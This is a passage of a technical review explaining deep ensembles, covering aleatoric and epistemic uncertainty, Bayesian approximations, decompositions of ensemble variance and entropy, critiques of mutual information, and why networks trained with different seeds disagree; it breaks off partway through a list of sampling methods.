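# Deep Ensembles: Estimating Epistemic Uncertainty from Networks Trained with Different Random Seeds

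## Two kinds of uncertainty and the Bayesian way of representing them

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that have the same architecture and training set and differ only in their random seed. The seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. The user averages the networks' predictions and treats their disagreement on an input as a sign of how little the training data determines the right prediction for it. This is useful because a single network often gives a confident answer even when its training data doesn't support one.

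The method relies on the fact that networks can agree about everything in their training data and still disagree about a new input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind language models) to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every valid training string followed two rules, having as many opening as closing parentheses and nesting them properly, and every invalid string broke both. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting fails. With all other settings equal, changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, could move the share of these strings that a network rejected by more than 90 percentage points. Because either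 rule fits the training data, two networks that differ only in their seed can fit that data equally well and still give opposite answers to ")(".

The same thing happens with natural data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs with subject and object swapped ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor).

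Networks can also disagree on ordinary inputs. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained groups of 50 medical image classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which a group was not unanimous ranged from 1.2%, for one set of blood-cell classifiers, to 50%, for one set of breast-ultrasound classifiers. Some of the disagreement at the upper end may come from networks that really were worse, because the statistical test has little power on small datasets (in one ultrasound group, it could not distinguish accuracies up to 16 points apart).

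### Randomness and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a fair coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% probability. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome, and watching more tosses doesn't reduce it. Not knowing what the word means is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be removed with a dictionary. The disagreement over ")(" is also epistemic, because one labelled example would show which rule applies.

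The distinction matters when there is an alternative to answering. Collecting more labels or passing the case to a person who knows more may help if the uncertainty is epistemic, but collecting more data of the same kind wastes money if it is aleatoric.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and even about whether there is a single line. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the uncertainty in a coin toss looks aleatoric but becomes epistemic once someone measures the coin's full physical state. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example closer to machine learning, in which two classes that overlap when a model is given one feature may separate cleanly when it is given a second. Adding the feature turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which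 the model can reduce by learning, though it needs more data to do so. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the split a modelling convention, which seems right. The split can still be useful, but any measurement of epistemic uncertainty is relative to a choice of inputs and model class.

Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" uncertainty should measure. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) separates three usages: disagreement between plausible models, the number of models that remain plausible, and how well the training data supports a prediction. Uncertainty can be high in one of these senses and low in another. Deep ensembles measure disagreement directly, but the other two can only be inferred.

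### From prior to prediction

The Bayesian approach gives epistemic uncertainty a precise form by putting probabilities on the models themselves. Write w for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. The prior p(w) states how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrives. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the observed data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the plausibility of each setting after seeing the data:

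p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict the outcome y at a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In the parentheses example, suppose only two hypotheses exist, the counting rule and the nesting rule, each with prior probability one half. Both give probability 1 to every training label, so their likelihoods are equal and their posterior probabilities are also one half. The posterior predictive probability that ")(" is valid is therefore 50%, and it would stay at 50% after another million training strings of the same kind.

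That average doesn't show where the 50% came from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who considers every possible bias equally likely both give heads a probability of one half. The two differ in how widely their hypotheses are spread. In classification, the usual measure of this spread is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and log 2 for an even choice between two outcomes. For ")(", the averaged prediction has entropy log 2 while each rule is certain, so all of that entropy counts as epistemic. For the coin known to be fair, both terms equal log 2 and the difference is zero.

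Mutual information can differ from the amount of uncertainty that more training data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, with finite data, it is only an estimate of the long-run reduction and can be a poor one. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the two can contradict each other. In Young's example, all training inputs come from one region, where labels are fair coin flips, and the query lies in a second region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. The mutual information at the query stays at log 2 however large the training set grows, but a single observation from the second region reduces it to zero. Therefore, no definition can make epistemic uncertainty both equal to mutual information and removable by more data from the training source.

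The example is a boundary case because none of the training data comes from the second region. Young shows that if even a small fraction η did, the uncertainty would shrink geometrically, though only after roughly 1/η examples. But people most want an uncertainty estimate for inputs that the training data barely covers. Epistemic uncertainty is best understood as uncertainty that some further data could remove, though that data may have to come from a new region.

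### Approximating a posterior nobody can compute

For a neural network, the posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, p(D), averages the likelihood over every setting of the weights. This integral has no closed form, and evaluating it on a grid is impractical, since ten values per weight would require 10 to the power of a million evaluations for a network of a million weights. The posterior also tends to have many separate peaks, so an approximation that is good near one of them may miss most of the others. The position paper *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) notes that most methods that need little computation nonetheless centre on a single optimum.

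Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, commonly an independent Gaussian for each weight. It adjusts this distribution's parameters to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between it and the posterior. Learning a mean and a variance for every weight doubles the number of parameters.

The Laplace approximation works on an ordinary network that has already been trained. It fits a Gaussian around the weights at a peak of the posterior. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves steeply.

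Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the network several times and treats the varying outputs as draws from an approximate posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell questioned this interpretation in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), the paper that established deep ensembles as an uncertainty method. They noted that a real posterior depends on the data, whereas users often set the dropout rate without consulting the data, and suggested that dropout then looks more like an ensemble of networks that share weights.

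Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It simulates a particle sliding over the posterior's surface and records its positions, which become true samples if the simulation runs long enough. This takes a great deal of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The paper offers HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a method to deploy.

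### Gaussian processes and the bootstrap

One family of models avoids the problem. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance, that is, how strongly the function's values at x and x′ move together. Updating on data takes only linear algebra. With training inputs X and observation noise of variance σ², the posterior variance of the function at x is

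k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the part that the data removes. For a fixed kernel the observed outcomes do not enter at all; only the positions of the training inputs count, so the variance is small near the data and returns towards its prior value where the kernel links x to none of the training inputs. Gaussian processes matter for neural networks because of a result that Gillis and Trappenberg trace to Lee and colleagues in 2018: a deep Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. In that limit there is an exact posterior to compare an ensemble with.

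The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a prior. It repeatedly draws N points with replacement from a dataset of N points and refits the model each time. The spread of the refitted models estimates how much the result would change with a different sample. Each resampled dataset contains on average about 63% of the original points, since the chance of drawing a given point at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1 − 1/e as N grows. An ensemble trained on bootstrap samples can approximate a posterior whose prior carries little information, according to *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (2025). Changing the random seed instead keeps the data fixed and varies only the training run.

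### Scoring a probabilistic prediction

Researchers judge predicted probabilities against observed outcomes because the correct uncertainty for an input can't be observed. A scoring rule gives each prediction a number, and the rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The most common one is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(y | x), where lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected NLL of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50% and 0.76 for a forecast of 90%. The overconfident forecast therefore scores worse in this example than the 50% forecast. The Brier score, which squares the gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, is also proper. So is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which similarly compares the whole forecast distribution with the observed value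 for quantities such as temperature.

Calibration is a narrower property. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Both NLL and calibration are normally computed on the ensemble's averaged prediction, so an ensemble can do well on either even if the disagreement among its members hasn't isolated epistemic uncertainty.

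### Committees, bagging and predicted variances

The ideas behind deep ensembles are decades older than the name. Hansen and Salamon, who were interested in accuracy, argued in 1990 that networks trained from different starting weights reach different solutions and make different mistakes, so a vote among them should be wrong less often than the individual networks. Nix and Weigend showed in 1994 how a network could output a variance alongside its prediction to represent noise that differs from one input to another. In 1996, Breiman's bagging trained each model on its own bootstrap sample and averaged the results. Bayesian neural networks developed in the same years, with MacKay's work in 1992 and Neal's use of HMC in 1995.

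Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combined the committee with the predicted variance and gave every member the full training set. They presented the result as an alternative to Bayesian networks, but many users have since treated it as a form of Bayesian inference. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe a Google DeepMind weather model that represents epistemic uncertainty with four independently trained networks. They write down the posterior predictive integral and then replace it with the four networks, a step they call informal.

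Using the variation between seeds in place of a posterior needs justification, because the two have different origins. A posterior follows from a prior and a likelihood by Bayes' rule, whereas the spread of an ensemble depends on how the starting weights were drawn and the path the optimiser took, neither of which was chosen to express a belief. We need mathematics and experiments to determine whether this substitution works, and for which inputs and purposes.

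## How an ensemble is trained and how its mean and variance are computed

An ordinary regression network outputs one number and learns by minimising squared error, so it can't express how noisy the outcome is. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore use the second output that Nix and Weigend introduced. For an input x, each network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training treats the observed outcome y as a draw from the Gaussian with that mean and variance. The loss is the NLL of this Gaussian:

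½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

Where the network's errors are large, a larger variance reduces the second term of the loss but increases the first. If the squared errors around some input average 0.10, the loss there is lowest when the network outputs a variance of 0.10. To keep the variance positive, the researchers pass the raw output z through the softplus function, log(1 + exp(z)), and add about one millionth so that dividing by the variance stays numerically stable.

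Classifiers need no extra output because their last layer already gives a probability for each class. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct class.

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the number of members, M. The default is 5.
2. Draw separate random starting weights for each member.
3. Train each member on the full training set, shuffled in its own random order. Members exchange no information, so they can train in parallel.
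4. Optionally, add adversarial examples during training.
5. For a new input, run every member and average the predicted distributions with equal weights.

An adversarial example is a training input moved slightly in a direction that raises the loss. It is computed as x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), with ε set to 1% of each input's range, and each ensemble member is trained to predict the original outcome at both x and x′. This smooths the predictions around the training points. Adversarial training helped at every ensemble size on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers it helped a single network slightly and larger ensembles hardly at all. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that it isn't strictly necessary, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe the method without it.

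The variance output matters more. Before 2016, a common shortcut was to train several networks on squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the whole uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this shortcut on 20 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3, and found that learning the variance worked better. This is because if five networks predict nearly the same curve, their spread is close to zero, but new observations still scatter around the curve by about 3.

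Gillis and Trappenberg describe a problem with training the variance output. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so a point with a predicted variance of 10 produces a gradient only one hundredth as large as a point with the same error and a predicted variance of 0.1. If a network fits some region badly, training can therefore raise the predicted variance there and largely stop improving the mean. In 2022, Seitzer and colleagues proposed reweighting the points to offset this effect.

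Because of this, the learned variance can include a network's systematic error as well as noise. In an extreme case, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, 2026) trained networks to imitate engineering simulations that always return the same answer for the same input. One of their models, a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, also learned a variance. Since the data contained no randomness, they interpreted that variance as the model's misfit.

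### Why each member sees all the data

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging and found that it made performance worse. With bagging, each member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct training points, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

The argument for training every member on the full dataset draws on Breiman's analysis of random forests, in which an ensemble's error is low when its members are individually accurate and only weakly correlated. Resampling the data reduces the correlation but also makes each member less accurate. It is worthwhile for a model that always reaches the same solution on the same data, because resampling is then the only source of variety. Neural networks have many solutions, and random starting weights and random shuffling already lead them to different ones. Without resampling, however, the spread of the members' predictions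 doesn't measure how much the predictions would change with a different training set.

### What it costs

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and M times as much storage as a single network, and each prediction requires M network evaluations. In the NVIDIA comparison, the five-member ensemble needed five training runs and five evaluations per case. Monte Carlo dropout needed one training run but 20 evaluations, while the Gaussian process model needed one of each. Tangsali and colleagues note that running the members in parallel reduces the elapsed time but not the total computation. If memory is limited, a user can train one smaller network to approximate the ensemble's averaged prediction.

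The default of five networks is a compromise between this cost and diminishing returns. On ImageNet photographs, going from one network to five lowered the NLL from 0.959 to 0.809, while adding five more lowered it only to 0.789. These figures measure the quality of the averaged prediction. Estimating the spread of the members equally well takes many more networks, for reasons given at the end of this section.

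### The mean and variance of the averaged prediction

Averaging the members' distributions produces a mixture:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x)

To draw from it, one picks a member at random and then draws an outcome from that member's prediction. Its mean μ\* is the average of the member means:

μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

The variance takes one more step. For any distribution, the average of y² equals the variance plus the squared mean. For member m this is σₘ² + μₘ², and for the mixture it is the average of those values. Subtracting the squared mean of the mixture gives

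σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

and regrouping the terms gives

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ\*)²

The first term is the average of the variances that the members predict, and users read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the member means, or seed disagreement, and users read it as epistemic uncertainty. The identity is algebraic and holds for any member distributions, but the two readings are interpretations. The first assumes that the members have learned the noise correctly, and the second assumes that predictions vary across seeds about as much as knowledge is lacking.

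Suppose five members predict means of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 2.2, and their predicted variances average 0.10. The mixture's mean is 2.2. The members' deviations from it are −0.2, 0.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 0, and their squares sum to 0.40, so the epistemic part of the variance is 0.40/5 = 0.08. The total variance is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18, which gives a standard deviation of 0.42. If all five members predicted 2.2 with an average variance of 0.18, the mean and total variance would be the same, but the epistemic part would be zero. A user deciding whether to collect more data would need to see the two parts separately to distinguish these cases.

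### What one Gaussian leaves out

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, because its quantiles and probabilities are easy to compute. The Gaussian approximates the mixture well when the members' predictions overlap heavily, as in the example above.

Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian is very misleading when the members' predictions form separate groups. Suppose two members predict 0 and two predict 10, each with a variance of 1. The mixture has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 + 25 = 26. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has 16% of its probability between 4 and 6, while the mixture has about 0.003% there because no member predicts a value near 5. The Gaussian's 95% interval runs from −5 to 15, compared with −1.6 to 11.6 for the mixture. The Gaussian's mean and variance are correct, but it doesn't show that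 there are two candidate answers. Storing the members' separate predictions preserves that information and takes almost no extra computing resources once the networks have run.

The members' separate predictions are also needed when the quantity of interest combines many outputs. Tangsali and colleagues predicted pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface and added them up to get the drag. They computed the drag's uncertainty first by combining the variances at all the points as if they were independent, and then by calculating the drag for each member and taking the spread of the five results. Over 300 car shapes, the ensemble's average standard deviation for drag differed between the two methods by a factor of 15 to 22, because the first method ignores the covariances between points, which are part of the variance of a sum.

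### Splitting the entropy of a classifier

For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities. Averaging the logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, gives a different result. If one member assigns a class a probability of 99% and another assigns it 50%, the averaged probability is 74.5%, but averaging the logits and converting back gives 91%. The decomposition below applies only to averaged probabilities.

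Write pₘ(k) for the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄(k) for the average over members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) log p̄(k) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log p̄(k)

The second form only writes out the first p̄ as an average. Splitting log p̄(k) into log pₘ(k) minus log [pₘ(k)/p̄(k)] then gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ p(k) log [p(k)/q(k)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the members' average entropy, which users read as aleatoric. The second is the mutual information, which they read as epistemic. It is the average divergence of a member from the ensemble's prediction, and it is zero only if all members give the same probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the sum of these divergences as their measure of disagreement, so their number is M times the mutual information.

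*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity because it requires the model's parameters to be random. The ensemble formula meets this requirement by treating the M trained networks as equally likely draws of the parameters.

For example, five members might assign the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and its entropy, using base-2 logarithms, is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. A prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and a prediction of 0.5 has 1 bit. The average entropy is therefore (4 × 0.469 + 1)/5 = 0.575 bits, which leaves 0.425 bits of mutual information. If all five members predicted 0.5, the average prediction and the total of 1 bit would be the same, but all of it would count as aleatoric because the members' predictions would not differ.

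### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

The most cited critique, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), accepts this algebra but rejects the interpretation. It represents a model's knowledge of a yes/no question as a distribution over θ, the unknown probability of "yes". An ensemble's members are then samples from that distribution. The paper lists properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and shows that mutual information lacks several of them.

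One property is that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest when every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. For that distribution, mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when θ is equally likely to be exactly 0 or exactly 1. This second distribution arguably represents more knowledge than the first, because it implies that the outcome is deterministic.

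They also want the measure to stay the same when the distribution moves along the scale without changing shape. Mutual information changes under such a shift. It is 0.03 bits for two members that answer 40% and 60%, but 0.11 bits for two that answer 80% and 100%, although both pairs are 20 points apart.

Wimmer and colleagues also criticize treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before any data arrives, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even for a fair coin flip. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

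Their experiments with ten-member ensembles, and with Laplace approximations for comparison, show odd behaviour of this kind in trained networks. As they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, though the noise in the images hadn't changed. When they shrank handwritten digits to 3 by 3 pixels, the ensemble's accuracy collapsed but its epistemic estimate stayed low and nearly flat. Giving each member more capacity greatly lowered the aleatoric estimate, so it can't depend on the data alone.

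However, these experiments don't separate the effect of the measure from that of the ensemble itself. The Laplace approximation used the same formulas and often behaved differently. When models trained on rectangles were tested on polygons, the Laplace approximation showed a rise almost only in the epistemic estimate, while the ensemble showed a rise in both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. Some of the ensemble's odd behaviour must therefore come from how much its members vary, which no formula applied afterwards can correct.

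The first objection also looks weaker given what mutual information is for. Mutual information is symmetric, so it equals the amount that one observed outcome is expected to reveal about θ. One outcome determines θ if θ must be 0 or 1, but reveals little if every value from 0 to 1 is plausible. Houlsby and colleagues promoted the measure in 2011 as a way to choose which examples to label next. The ranking is correct for that purpose, but the measure is a poor guide to how much remains unknown in total.

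According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, mutual information can be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. The paper adds that mutual information is still the best estimate available from the model's current beliefs (a Bayes estimator) if unlimited further data would determine the model's parameters.

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a replacement for the mutual information. It objects that the mutual information compares the members with their average p̄ as if p̄ were the true distribution, although there may be no plausible model that predicts p̄. The replacement compares the members with one another by averaging KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) over all pairs. The aleatoric term is unchanged. The new epistemic term equals the mutual information plus the average of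 KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ), so it is never smaller than the mutual information.

In the example with 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the pairwise measure is 1.01 bits instead of 0.425. Adding the aleatoric 0.575 bits gives 1.59 bits. A prediction about two classes has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so the total is no longer an entropy. The pairwise measure also doesn't resolve the first objection. It is 0.72 bits when all values of θ are equally plausible, but infinite when θ must be 0 or 1, because each hypothesis rules out what the other predicts. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the same property makes the measure unstable in practice, because one member with a near-zero probability can dominate the result. They describe a bounded version that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but don't claim it detects unfamiliar inputs better.

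The choice between mutual information and the pairwise measure has made little difference for separately trained networks. Schweighofer and colleagues used both to distinguish ordinary ImageNet photographs from images of unknown classes. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. An ensemble of separately trained networks scored 0.717 with mutual information and 0.718 with the pairwise measure. On photographs selected because they fool classifiers, mutual information did slightly better, at 0.890 against 0.880. The pairwise measure did clearly better for Monte Carlo dropout (0.720 against 0.682 on the unknown classes) and for ensembles that vary only the last layer.

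Another replacement is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class separately, as in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). For two classes, the total p̄(1 − p̄) splits into the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) and the variance of the pₘ. In the running example, 0.25 splits into 0.122 and 0.128. Shifting the distribution along the scale no longer changes the measure, since the pairs 40%/60% and 80%/100% both have a variance of 0.01. But certainty that θ is either 0 or 1 still scores higher (0.25) than complete ignorance (0.083). *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) builds its measures from distances between distributions.

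Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that axioms are the wrong test, because each measure follows from a choice of loss. They imagine drawing outcomes from each member's own prediction and scoring the true distribution p on those outcomes. Under log loss, the average score over members splits into three parts:

KL(p̄ ‖ p) + mutual information + average member entropy

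With squared loss, the last two parts become the variance and the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ). The first part compares the ensemble with the truth, so it can't be computed from the members alone. If five members all assigned 99% probability to the wrong class, the mutual information would be zero and only the first part would reflect the failure.

Alamri and colleagues add that the label "epistemic" depends on what the user deploys. Someone who will deploy one of the five networks, chosen at random, faces 0.425 bits of uncertainty from not knowing which model will answer. Someone who deploys the average has a single model, and the same 0.425 bits are part of its 1 bit of entropy. Their derivation explains why several measures coexist, but it doesn't make any of them a measure of ignorance. Under log loss, mutual information is still low when the members' predictions are spread evenly. It is safest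 to read an ensemble's mutual information literally, as a measure of how much these particular members disagree.

### How well a few members determine the variance

The mean and variance so far describe only the five trained members. But a user who reads their spread as epistemic uncertainty wants to know about all the networks the training procedure could have produced, and the five are a small sample of those.

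The mixture formula divides the sum of squared deviations by M. This is correct for the mixture itself, but it underestimates the variance across all seeds because the deviations are measured from the sample's own mean. On average, the estimate is (M − 1)/M of the true value, or 20% too low with five members. Dividing by M − 1 instead removes the bias. In the regression example, this raises the epistemic part from 0.08 to 0.10 and the total from 0.18 to 0.20.

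The random error is much larger than this bias. If the members' predictions at an input are Gaussian across seeds, the corrected sample variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, and its relative standard error is √(2/(M − 1)). *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this distribution applies to ensembles of infinitely wide networks. For real networks it is an approximation.

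| Members | Average shortfall when dividing by M | Relative standard error of the corrected variance | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 47% | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 50 | 2% | 20% | 0.70 to 1.6 |

If five members give a variance estimate of 0.10, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.83. The relative error of the standard deviation is about half that of the variance. Tangsali and colleagues estimate it at roughly 35% for five samples and 16% for 20, and add that independently trained networks may not behave like ideal Gaussian draws.

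Comparisons between inputs are also noisy. If two inputs have the same true variance and their estimates are independent, then with five Gaussian members the larger estimate is more than twice the smaller one 52% of the time. A single pair of estimates is therefore weak evidence of which input has higher epistemic uncertainty, unless the difference is large.

Ranking many inputs by their spread is more reliable than estimating the spread at one input, because the true spread often varies between inputs by much more than a factor of two. Tangsali and colleagues checked this with Monte Carlo dropout on the airflow around a wing section. They ranked locations by the spread of 5, 10 and 20 passes and compared each ranking with the one from 40 passes. The rank correlations were 0.86, 0.94 and 0.98. Averages over a test set are also steadier than estimates at single inputs, provided the errors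 at different inputs aren't all shared.

The Gaussian calculation is too optimistic when seeds produce a few distinct answers, as they did for the string ")(". If one training run in ten would lead to a different answer, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing that answer entirely. The chance falls to 35% with ten members and about 0.5% with 50. Wimmer and colleagues likewise note that ensembles of five to ten networks should be expected to undersample rarer predictions.

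Mutual information from a small ensemble is also too low on average. The members' average entropy is unbiased, but the entropy of their average prediction tends to be lower than that of the average prediction over all seeds. When the members differ only slightly, this makes the mutual information too low by a fraction of about 1/M, so again 20% with five members. Mutual information can't exceed log₂ M bits. With five members the limit is 2.3 bits, even in a task with 1,000 classes, where entropy can reach almost 10 bits.

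Adding members reduces all these errors, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement between members. Let V be the true variance of one network's prediction across seeds. The average of M independent networks has variance V/M, so if M is large, a second ensemble trained from new seeds would give nearly the same average. With V = 0.10, the standard deviation of the average across repeated ensembles is 0.14 for five members and 0.04 for 50. The averaged prediction improves with more members partly because this error shrinks.

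The sample variance, by contrast, converges to V as M grows. V depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure, so training 1,000 members would give a precise estimate of V but wouldn't reduce it. Someone who reported V/M as the epistemic uncertainty could make it as small as they liked by training more members, without learning anything new about the input.

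## How networks trained from different seeds differ

A linear classifier's loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, with one best set of predictions that training reaches from any starting weights. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, checked this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and trained the model again. None of the linear classifier's predictions on test images changed. When they added a hidden layer, the same change made test accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

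A hidden layer gives the loss many separate low points, partly because hidden units are interchangeable. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

A network with two hidden ReLU units and no biases outputs v₁ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ReLU(w₂x). With w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1, the output equals x for every input. Swapping the units gives w₁ = v₁ = −1 and w₂ = v₂ = 1, which reverses the direction of the weight vector but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between these two weight vectors, all four weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. If the task is to reproduce x, both original networks do so perfectly, but the one halfway between them fails for every input except 0. A layer of 256 units can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways, all of which give the same function.

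An ensemble of reordered copies of one network would show no disagreement, however far apart the copies' weights were. Seed disagreement must come from solutions that compute different functions, as the counting and nesting rules do for parentheses. "Mode" usually means a region of good weights, but some researchers use it to mean a distinct function. Two reordered copies lie in different regions but compute the same function, so they count as two modes under the first meaning and one under the second.

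### Weights and predictions across seeds

Most later work on this question builds on Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*. They wanted to explain why ensembles had done better in benchmarks than variational Bayesian networks. Their hypothesis was that separately trained networks reach different modes, while variational methods describe the surroundings of a single one. (Whether sampling several modes also approximates a posterior is a further claim.)

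Fort et al. (2019) trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They also trained the most accurate design on CIFAR-100 and a larger residual network on ImageNet. The weight vectors from different seeds were almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that the networks learned different functions, because two random directions in a million-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular. The networks' predictions are stronger evidence. Networks from different seeds gave different labels to many test images, and all pairs disagreed by about the same amount. Successive checkpoints from one training run agreed far more.

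Raw disagreement tends to give higher scores to less accurate networks, since a network that guesses at random disagrees with any other on most images. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the share of images on which two networks differ, d, by the error rate of the second network, 1 − a, and plotted the result against the accuracy a. They also calculated the score for two networks whose mistakes are statistically independent. If two such networks have 90% accuracy on ten classes, exactly one is wrong on 18% of images, and they predict different wrong classes on another 0.9%, so the score is 0.189/0.1 = 1.89. Real networks score lower because they tend to fail on the same difficult images. Summers and Dinneen's 90%-accurate networks, for example, differed on 10.7% of images, which gives a score of 1.07.

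Fort and colleagues compared separate training with four ways of sampling around one trained network:

- Dropout switches off random units.
- A diagonal Gaussian draws each weight independently, with a mean and spread taken from the last stretch of training.
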